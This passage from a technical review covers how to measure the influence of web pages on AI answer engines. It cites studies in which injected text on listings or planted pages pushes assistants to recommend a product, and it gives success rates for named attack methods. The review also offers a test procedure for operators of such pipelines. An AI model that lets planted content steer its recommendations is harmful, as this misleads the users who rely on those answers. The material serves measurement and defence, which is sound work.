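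reliability = 2r ÷ (1 + r) = 1.64 ÷ 1.82 = 0.90

Day-to-day chance therefore accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation.

Retrieval explained much more, accounting for 32 percent of the within-website variation (95 percent confidence interval 24 to 42). The researchers measured it by how often each page appeared in ChatGPT's replayed search results and how often it ranked in the top five. When they shuffled these figures among pages of the same website, the share explained fell to 0.05 percent.

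ChatGPT can cite a page only after the search returns it, so a measure of retrieval should predict citations better than a measure of anything earlier in the process. Retrieval therefore doesn't necessarily matter 11 times as much as content, since rewording a page might raise its citations by making the search return it more often. The difference was also less clear in the software market, where retrieval explained 30 percent and page features 10 percent, a gap that could be due to chance.

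The 32 percent figure compares retrieval in the replays with citations in the earlier daily answers. Chen and Koudas could see both the retrieved and the cited pages for each replayed ChatGPT answer, but they had to infer what the engine had retrieved for the earlier answers.

### A fitted model of brand mentions

In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026) analysed 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini models to see whether they mentioned a tracked brand that the prompt hadn't named. The data came from his own company, which sells software for measuring visibility in AI search, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

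For each answer, he could see whether the listed sources included the brand's own website, whether any of the engine's search queries named the brand, and whether the answer mentioned the brand.

| What the record showed | GPT answers that mentioned the brand | Gemini answers that mentioned the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the brand's site nor a search naming the brand | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| The brand's site only | 49.0% | 58.4% |
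| A search naming the brand only | 64.4% | 84.8% |
| Both | 91.4% | 100% |

A well-known brand might score higher on all three measures, so Tannenbaum also compared repeated answers to the same prompt. On average, the mention rate was 40.2 points higher on GPT and 49.0 points higher on Gemini when the sources included the brand's site. Lasting differences between brands or prompts can't explain this gap, but the direction of causation is unclear. The engine may mention a brand because it found the brand's site, or link to the site because it was already going to mention the brand.

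He then fitted a model to predict each mention:

log-odds of a mention = a + b × log-odds of past mention rate + c × site listed + d × brand in search + adjustment for type of question

The last two observed signals are each 1 if present and 0 if not. The past mention rate is (earlier mentions + 0.1) ÷ (earlier answers + 2). After four earlier answers, a brand mentioned in three of them has a rate of 0.52, and a brand mentioned in none has a rate of 0.02.

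Tannenbaum tested the model on later answers using AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen answer with a mention higher than a randomly chosen answer without one. Guessing would give 0.5. With past mentions alone, the model's AUC was 0.937 for GPT and 0.917 for Gemini. Adding the current signals raised these to 0.963 and 0.942.

The past-mention term is labelled the "prior", but Tannenbaum warns that it doesn't measure the language model's memory. An engine that finds the same favourable review every day may mention the brand each time, which would raise the past mention rate. A planted review on a site the brand doesn't own wouldn't show up in the two current signals unless the engine searched for the brand or listed the brand's own site, so the review's influence could look like prior knowledge.

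About a third of GPT's brand mentions and a fifth of Gemini's came in answers whose sources didn't include the brand's site. In a smaller test on ChatGPT, four prompts run ten times each produced no citations, yet one brand appeared in 30 of the 40 answers. Tannenbaum can't rule out that ChatGPT searched the web for those answers without linking to a source.

### How many answers a comparison needs

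Answer engines can cite different sources each time they receive the same query. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT every day for nine days. For each pair of answers to the same query, he divided the number of websites cited in both by the number cited in either. The median was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity. He also found that most of the text on the cited pages hadn't changed.

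Sielinski used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a website's share of all citations. The tester draws 200 answers at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the share. After the tester repeats this 1,000 times, the middle 95 percent of the results gives the confidence interval.

In one SearchGPT sample about running gear, Tom's Guide had 9.5 percent of citations (interval 5.5 to 12.5) and Runner's World had 6.0 percent (4.0 to 8.0). This sample doesn't establish which site is cited more, because a rough interval for the difference, treating the two shares as independent, runs from about −0.5 to 7.5 points. Sielinski concludes that the two may be tied because their intervals overlap, but two figures can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Repeated sampling was more informative, as Tom's Guide was the most-cited site over 25 samples taken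 ten minutes apart and its share was fairly stable.

A tester can calculate the required sample in advance. Suppose an engine makes a certain claim in 46 percent of its answers, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 54 percent after planting a page. The usual targets are 80 percent power, meaning the test would detect a true rise of this size 80 percent of the time, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of independent answers needed in each condition is:

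n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × 0.4968 ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 610

The tester needs about 610 answers before the change and 610 after it. Detecting a rise half as large, from 48 to 52 percent, takes about 2,450 answers in each condition.

Repeating one query 610 times wouldn't meet this requirement if the tester wants a result that applies to other queries. Answers to the same query tend to resemble each other, so each repeat adds less information than a new query. If k queries are each asked m times, and answers to the same query have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent answers is:

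k × m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With 61 queries, ten repeats of each and a correlation of 0.5 between repeats of the same query, the tester collects 610 answers that are equivalent to about 111 independent ones. Even unlimited repeats couldn't raise that above 122. Using the same queries before and after the change removes baseline differences between queries from the comparison, but the page's effect may still vary from query to query.

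Chen and Koudas found that a page's success was often specific to a query. How well a page matched a query explained 0.6 percent of ChatGPT's choices among competing pages. Adding the page's citations for other queries raised this to 5.5 percent, and adding its past citations for the same query raised it to 19.2 percent.

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that engines gave more consistent answers to prompts written by researchers than to questions from real users, so a test that uses only researchers' prompts may underestimate how much answers vary.

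### Engines that change during the test

A confidence interval based on one day's answers doesn't account for changes between days. On the first day of Sielinski's bird-feeder queries, National Geographic received 3.2 percent of Gemini's citations, with a confidence interval of 2.4 to 4.2 percent, but its average over the nine days was 0.5 percent.

Larger changes build up over weeks. Chen and Koudas split their 90 days into two-week periods and compared the citation counts of pages from the same website. Within a period, 63 to 67 percent of the variation was repeatable. Periods ten weeks apart shared only 14 percent of it for ChatGPT, 29 percent for Gemini and none for Perplexity.

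Product updates can cause sudden shifts. In Tannenbaum's GPT data, the model changed from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.4, and the mention rate when neither current signal was present rose from 1.8 percent to 6.3 percent. A tester who had planted a page just before the change and simply compared rates before and after might have credited the page with the whole increase.

Location, language and personalisation can also differ between two sets of answers. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) collected every answer from Milan with the same browser setup, and ran the engines and languages in parallel. Google's AI summaries for the Chinese and English versions of the same queries shared only 3.4 percent of their source websites. Keeping the location and account fixed makes such comparisons fairer, but it can't show how the results would differ for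 a user elsewhere or with another search history.

A control group measured at the same time protects against most of these problems. The tester could prepare similar pages on many subjects, edit a random half, and query all the subjects over the same days. If the rate rises from 46 to 54 percent for the edited pages and from 46 to 51 percent for the others, the estimated effect of the edits is 8 minus 5, or 3 percentage points.

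### What live data add, and where they need an experiment

Tests on live engines show which pages compete with a given page. ChatGPT rewrote each question into about four searches, and 97 percent of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for those searches, so a pipeline built from Google's results would mostly contain the wrong competitors. Controlled pipelines also can't show how often a commercial engine searches or how quickly its sources change.

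Observation alone couldn't show why ChatGPT cited high-ranked pages more often, so Chen and Koudas ran an experiment with search turned off. They gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the sources through every position. ChatGPT's model cited the same source 60 percent of the time when it came first and 43 percent when it came last, so position explains part of ChatGPT's preference for high-ranked pages. This effect is larger than the one Selvam and Ghosh found in their replays, though their swaps moved documents a shorter distance. Gemini's model cited sources at nearly the same rate in every position.

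Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence of prior knowledge than the unsupported brand mentions do. The researchers attached different brand names to the same product descriptions and told the model that the names were random. One description reached ChatGPT's top three in 80 percent of answers under one name and in 39 percent under another.

Both experiments used small models and fixed inputs, so they measure the generator and not the search. Unlike Nestaas and colleagues, who edited dummy pages on the live web, none of the three studies edited live pages. The link between a page's wording and its retrieval by these engines is therefore still only an association, and measuring how much wording affects retrieval would require an experiment that changes the wording.

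## What a change in the answer can say about the stage that caused it

An experiment that edited live pages could show how much wording changes an answer, but not necessarily how. An edit might get a page retrieved more often, raise it in the reranker's list or make it more persuasive to the generator. How well researchers can tell these apart depends on what they control and record:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they recorded | Access they had | Stage the result concerns |
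|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nestaas and colleagues | Injected text on their own web pages | Recommendations and citations | Black-box access, plus some details of Copilot's searches | Everything after retrieval, because the request named the site |
| Cuconasu and colleagues | Order and kind of passages | Correct answers | Control of the generator's prompt | Generator |
| Yin and colleagues, pipeline test | Text of one listing, then re-indexed | Whether the listing passed each stage | The whole pipeline | Retriever, reranker and generator in turn |
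| Yin and colleagues, position swap | Places of two listings | Reranker's top three; recommendations | Control of each stage's input | Reranker and generator separately |
| Selvam and Ghosh | Order and layout of documents in a recorded search | Citations | A record they could replay | Generator |
| Gerami and colleagues | Which documents the model read | How much answers varied in meaning | Control of the generator's prompt | Generator |
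| Kim and colleagues | Collection, retrieval settings or prompt | Whether the answer changed as expected | Control of all three | Whole pipeline, or generator alone |
| Chen and Koudas | Nothing on the live engines; source order and brand names in separate tests | Searches, ranked sources and citations | Partial access | Link between retrieval and citation; generator in the separate tests |
| Tannenbaum | Nothing | Searches, listed sources and brand mentions | Partial access | None, because the results are associations |

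The researchers traced an effect to one stage only when they had set that stage's input or recorded its output. A tester who sees only the answers can't do either.

### Why answers alone can't separate the stages

Suppose a tester moves a kettle listing with injected content to a different place among the ten listings that the reranker reads, and counts how often the assistant recommends the kettle. Let r be the listing's position entering the reranker and p its position entering the generator, from first to fifth. If the reranker drops the listing, the attempt counts as a failure. If r affects the answer only through p, then:

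P(success | r) = Σ P(p | r) × g(p)

The sum runs over the five places in the generator's input. P(p | r) is the chance that the reranker moves the listing from r to p, and g(p) is the chance that the generator recommends the kettle when its listing is at p. We can measure only the total from the answers, not P(p | r) or g(p) separately.

With two starting positions, there are ten unknown values of P(p | r) and five of g(p), but the tester measures only two success rates. Each additional starting position adds one measurement and five unknowns. Repeating the test makes the measured rates more precise but doesn't reduce the number of unknowns. The tester therefore can't identify the contributions of the two stages, because many combinations of values fit the same observations.

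Critics of experiments on people similarly object that an experiment can show a treatment's average effect without explaining how the effect comes about (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013, *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms (with discussions)*).

### Three rerankers with the same generator

Adding up P(p | r) over the five places gives the listing's chance of exposure, so the formula has a shorter form:

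success rate = exposure × success given exposure

Success given exposure is an average of g(p), weighted by how often the reranker puts the listing in each place. It can therefore change with r even though the generator does not receive r as input.

Suppose the generator recommends the kettle 70 percent of the time when its listing comes first and 40 percent when it comes fifth, and the reranker either puts the listing in one of those two places or drops it. When the listing enters the reranker in sixth place, it comes out first in 20 percent of runs and fifth in 40 percent. The success rate is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 30 percent. The tester then moves the listing to tenth place. Here are three ways in which a reranker might respond:

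| Starting position | Comes out first | Comes out fifth | Exposure | Success given exposure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth, all rerankers | 20% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Tenth, reranker A | 24% | 48% | 72% | 50% | 36% |
| Tenth, reranker B | 40% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Tenth, reranker C | 0% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 30% |

Reranker A passes the listing on more often than before. Reranker B passes it on as often as before but puts it first more often. The success rate rises by 6 points in both cases, so a tester who sees only the answers can't tell which reranker is running. With reranker C, the listing is passed on more often but loses its chance of coming first, and the two effects cancel. The tester would see no change and might conclude that position doesn't matter.

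The generator is the same in all three cases, so a change in success given exposure isn't evidence that the generator behaved differently. A swap before the reranker tests the reranker and generator together. If the reranker ignored input order, the swap would have no effect, no matter how strongly the generator preferred the first position.

The difference matters to an operator choosing a defence. Suppose the operator shuffles the five documents before the generator reads them, and the generator's success rate averages 50 percent across the five places. The move from sixth to tenth would still raise success from 30 to 36 percent with reranker A but would have no effect with reranker B. With reranker C, success would rise from 30 to 37.5 percent, because the shuffle would remove the poor placement that had offset the gain in exposure.

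Similar patterns appear in the results of Yin and colleagues for altered listings originally ranked sixth. These figures compare the frozen-context test with the end-to-end test, with 200 listings in each row:

| Method and retriever | Exposure | Success given exposure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, dense | 60.0% → 63.0% | 90.8% → 91.3% | 54.5% → 57.5% |
| CORE-review, BM25 | 72.5% → 72.0% | 82.8% → 90.3% | 60.0% → 65.0% |
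| RAF, BM25 | 20.5% → 16.0% | 31.7% → 40.6% | 6.5% → 6.5% |

TAP's gain coincided with more of its listings reaching the generator, while CORE-review's came entirely from the generator recommending its listings more often once they reached it. RAF succeeded 13 times in each test, although 41 of its listings reached the generator in the first and only 32 in the second. The success rates alone would not have shown these differences, but chance could explain any of these changes, and re-indexing changes more than one position.

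### When the formula leaves something out

The formula counts a dropped document as a failure, but a model can recommend a product whose listing it hasn't read. In the answers that Chen and Koudas collected, ChatGPT often named brands that no cited page mentioned. Tannenbaum allows for this with a term for mentions without exposure:

P(mention) = P(exposed) × P(mention | exposed) + P(not exposed) × P(mention | not exposed)

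His full version also separates answers where the engine searched from those where it didn't. About a fifth of Gemini's brand mentions came without the brand's own website, though other sites may have named the brand.

Ignoring recommendations the assistant would make without reading the listing overstates the effect of exposure. Suppose the assistant recommends a well-known kettle 50 percent of the time when it reads the listing and 20 percent when it doesn't. Raising exposure from 60 to 72 percent then increases recommendations by 3.6 points, not the 6 points calculated by ignoring the 20 percent baseline. Testers can measure the baseline by removing the document, or bring it close to zero by inventing a product, as Nestaas and colleagues did.

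A listing's starting position can also affect the answer without changing p. Moving the listing may lead the reranker to choose different rivals or order them differently, and the generator reads those rivals too. Strictly, p should therefore stand for the whole ordered list. Ten listings can produce 30,240 ordered lists of five, too many for a tester to measure each one's success rate. As a compromise, a tester can record the whole list and check whether the rivals changed.

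### Observations that separate the stages

A complete record of the documents the generator read would distinguish the three rerankers in the example. It would show exposure rising from 60 to 72 percent with reranker A, staying at 60 percent with B and rising to 75 percent with C. The record has to exclude documents that the search found but the generator didn't read. If it also includes the order, the tester can calculate P(p | r) for every place.

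Such a record still isn't enough to measure g(p) reliably, because rerankers put better documents first, which confounds position with quality. Measuring g(p) requires control over the order of the documents.

Chen and Koudas included this control in their test with rotated sources. The search engine's original ranking still predicted citations after the rotation, so position was only part of the reason ChatGPT preferred top-ranked pages. Gemini's model showed no sign of a position effect. In a pipeline with a generator like that, g(p) would be nearly constant, so a swap before the reranker could change the success rate only by changing the document's exposure or its rivals.

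Knowing g(p) but not exposure narrows the possible explanations without showing which is right. With the example's generator, a success rate of 36 percent could mean exposure of 51 percent, if the listing always came first when it got through, or 90 percent, if it always came fifth. A success rate of 30 percent could mean exposure anywhere from 43 to 75 percent. Exposure could therefore have risen or fallen when the listing moved.

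A tester who has no record of the generator's input can still find evidence that a document reached it by placing an exposure marker, a harmless and unique fact, in the document. For example, the seller could give the kettle's colour a name that appears nowhere else. If the answer uses that name, the generator almost certainly received the listing, unless the name came from the query or an earlier conversation. If the name is missing, the generator may have received the listing and left the colour out. The share of answers that contain the marker is therefore a minimum estimate of how often the generator received the listing.

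A marker also reintroduces two unknown factors, because the marker rate is exposure multiplied by the chance that the generator repeats the marker. A frozen-context test can measure that chance. If the generator repeats the name 95 percent of the time wherever the listing appears, marker rates of 57 and 68.4 percent imply exposure of 60 and 72 percent. If it repeats the name only when the listing comes first, a change in the marker rate could come from placement alone. The marker has to stay in the document throughout the comparison, since adding it changes the text. Asking directly about the colour would make the marker appear more often, but it could also change which documents the retriever finds.

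Answers can also reveal which retriever a service uses. In *The TellTail of Embeddings*, Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) tested 53 dense retrievers using a method with access to only 19 of them. When a system showed the passages it retrieved, the method ran the same queries with each candidate retriever and looked for matches. When the system showed only answers, the method used queries designed to bring up a chosen topic with one retriever but not with others.

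| What the tester could see | Retrievers classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Full ranking of passages | 100% |
| Top three passages, unordered | 94.3% |
| Generated answer only | 92.5% |

These figures are less impressive if they count "none of the candidates" as correct for the 34 retrievers that the method couldn't access. Someone who always gave that answer would then score 64 percent. Correctly identifying the retriever also doesn't show whether a particular document reached the generator, which depends on the rest of the collection, how the system splits pages, whether it rewrites queries and what the reranker does. But a tester who knows the retriever can run a copy and compare how it scores two versions of a page.

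Tracing an effect to the generator doesn't fully explain it either. Selvam and Ghosh used a language model to check whether structured text changed what the answers said or only which source they credited. With either layout, answers were about equally likely to state facts that both documents supported, with a difference of 0.8 percentage points. The target's chance of being credited for those facts rose by 3.6 points with structured text. The researchers planned this analysis after seeing the main results and didn't correct it for multiple tests, so it only suggests that layout affected credit more than content.

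### What a position swap assumes

A swap isolates the effect of position only if the document's text stays the same. If an outsider changes a page's rank by editing it, the later stages also process the new text. Rewording the query has a similar drawback, since the later stages may process the new query. Adding other documents can move a page without changing its text, but it also changes which documents the page competes with.

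The tester also needs to know which document moved the other way, because its move can affect the answer too. Repeating the swap with several rivals helps separate the two effects. The choice of rival mattered somewhat in Selvam and Ghosh's replay, where excluding the ten pairs that failed the human check raised the estimated position effect from 7.9 to 9.6 points.

The system has to stay the same during the test, so the tester should collect the answers for both positions over the same period.

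Trials also must not affect one another. An earlier answer may influence a later one if the tester stays in the same conversation. Altered documents can also interfere with each other. If a tester adds 200 altered listings to an index at once, several may compete for the same query. The absence of such interference is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), one of the conditions listed in *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025).

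### What causal mediation analysis adds

Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. In a position swap, the treatment is the listing's starting position, the mediator can be exposure, and the outcome is a recommendation. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) show in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that the total effect is the sum of an effect through the mediator and a direct effect. Here, the direct effect comes from the position the reranker gives the listing when passing it on.

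If the example's rates of success given exposure apply equally to all the listings, the 6-point gain comes entirely from exposure with reranker A and entirely from placement with reranker B. With reranker C, the extra 15 points of exposure add 6 points of success at the new rate of 40 percent, and the worse placement takes away 6. At the old rate of 50 percent, both figures would be 7.5. The sizes of the two parts can therefore depend on which condition the tester uses as the baseline, even though their total doesn't.

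The calculation assumes sequential ignorability, which has two parts. The treatment must be as good as random, which the tester can ensure by assigning starting positions at random. The mediator must also be as good as random among cases with the same treatment and the same recorded background characteristics. Exposure, the mediator here, usually isn't as good as random, because a listing that suits the query is more likely both to pass the reranker and to be recommended.

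Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters could randomise the report but not the students' concern about public order, which was the proposed mediator. A student's political ideology could affect both that concern and their tolerance of the rally. The second part of the assumption cannot be tested directly, even in a randomised experiment, so Imai and colleagues recommend calculating how strong a hidden influence would have to be to change the conclusion.

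According to *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2012), a single experiment without this assumption gives only a range for the effect through the mediator, and the range doesn't settle whether the effect is positive or negative. If the tester knows reranker A's exposure and success rates but used different listings in sixth and tenth place, the effect through exposure could be anywhere from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 36. The range is this wide because the listings that get through from one position might not be those that get through from the other.

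Testing the same listings in both positions removes much of this uncertainty. Suppose the tester tries 100 listings with reranker A, running it at temperature zero so that its rankings are repeatable:

| Listings that reached the generator | Number | Recommended from sixth | Recommended from tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| From both positions | 55 | 27 | 27 |
| Only from sixth | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Only from tenth | 17 | 0 | 9 |
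| From neither | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 36 |

Nine recommendations came from listings that gained exposure, and three disappeared with listings that lost it. The net change among the 55 listings that got through both times was zero. The tester can therefore account for the 6-point gain without assuming that exposure was random. Gains and losses among those 55 could still have cancelled out, so the tester should report both.

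In a crossover design, the researcher runs a case under one treatment, records the mediator, and then runs the same case under a different treatment while holding the mediator at the recorded value. According to Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, setting the mediator by hand must not itself change the outcome, and the first run must not affect the second. The second condition is hard to meet with people. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) suggests interviewing survey respondents again weeks later, at extra cost.

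Both conditions are easier to meet with a pipeline. A fresh model call carries nothing over from the last one, unless the service stores conversations or personalises its answers. The tester can also save the exact prompt built from the reranker's output and send it to the generator again. If the answers differ by more than ordinary variation, something other than the prompt affects them.

An edited page is harder to analyse because the edit may change the page's rank in the retriever, which can affect both whether the page reaches the generator and where it appears there. The rank is therefore a confounder that the treatment (the edit) affects. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) explains that the direct and indirect effects aren't identified in that situation without further assumptions, even if the researcher has recorded the confounder. The tester therefore needs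 separate experiments on the reranker and generator, as well as a record of the retriever's ranks.

When a tester can't set the mediator, *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) suggests an encouragement design, which randomises something that makes a change in the mediator more likely. For example, a developer could randomly add a search hint that raises a page's exposure from 20 to 60 percent. If the share of answers repeating the page's claim rises from 5 to 25 percent, the estimated effect of exposure is 20 ÷ 40, or 50 percentage points. This estimate applies only to queries where the hint changes exposure. It assumes that the hint never lowers exposure and that it affects the answer only through exposure. Naming the page's website in the question would probably violate the second assumption, because the model might give the site more weight.

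### A procedure for testing one's own pipeline

The operator of a pipeline can avoid most of these problems by recording every stage and testing a private copy with harmless injected content.

1. Before running anything, write down which stage the test concerns, what counts as success, which documents will move and how many queries and repeats to use.
2. For every run, save the query as the retriever received it, the retrieved list, the reranker's input and output, the generator's exact prompt and the answer. Record the versions of the models and the index.
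3. Run the pipeline several times with nothing changed. Then replay the saved prompts and compare the answers with the originals. This shows how much answers vary by chance and whether the replay behaves like the real system.
4. Remove the injected document and count how often the answer still meets the definition of success.
5. Swap the document with a known rival in the reranker's input. Use software to confirm that nothing else changed, and alternate the two orders at random. Count the documents that gained exposure, lost it or changed places in the generator's input.
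6. Take the five documents that the generator would normally read and move the injected one through all five places, shuffling the others. This measures g(p) for each document.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with the original text and with a harmless edit of the same length, to isolate the effect of the injected content.
8. Use the formula to predict each document's success rate from the results of steps 5 and 6, add the baseline from step 4 for runs in which the reranker dropped it, and average the predictions. Then compare the average with the success rate of the complete pipeline. If they differ by more than chance would explain, look for changes in the rival documents or differences between the test prompts and the real ones.
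9. To test an edit, re-index the document and run the whole pipeline again. Report this total effect separately from the effect of position.
10. Publish the counts at every stage with confidence intervals, and say which inputs and outputs the test didn't record.
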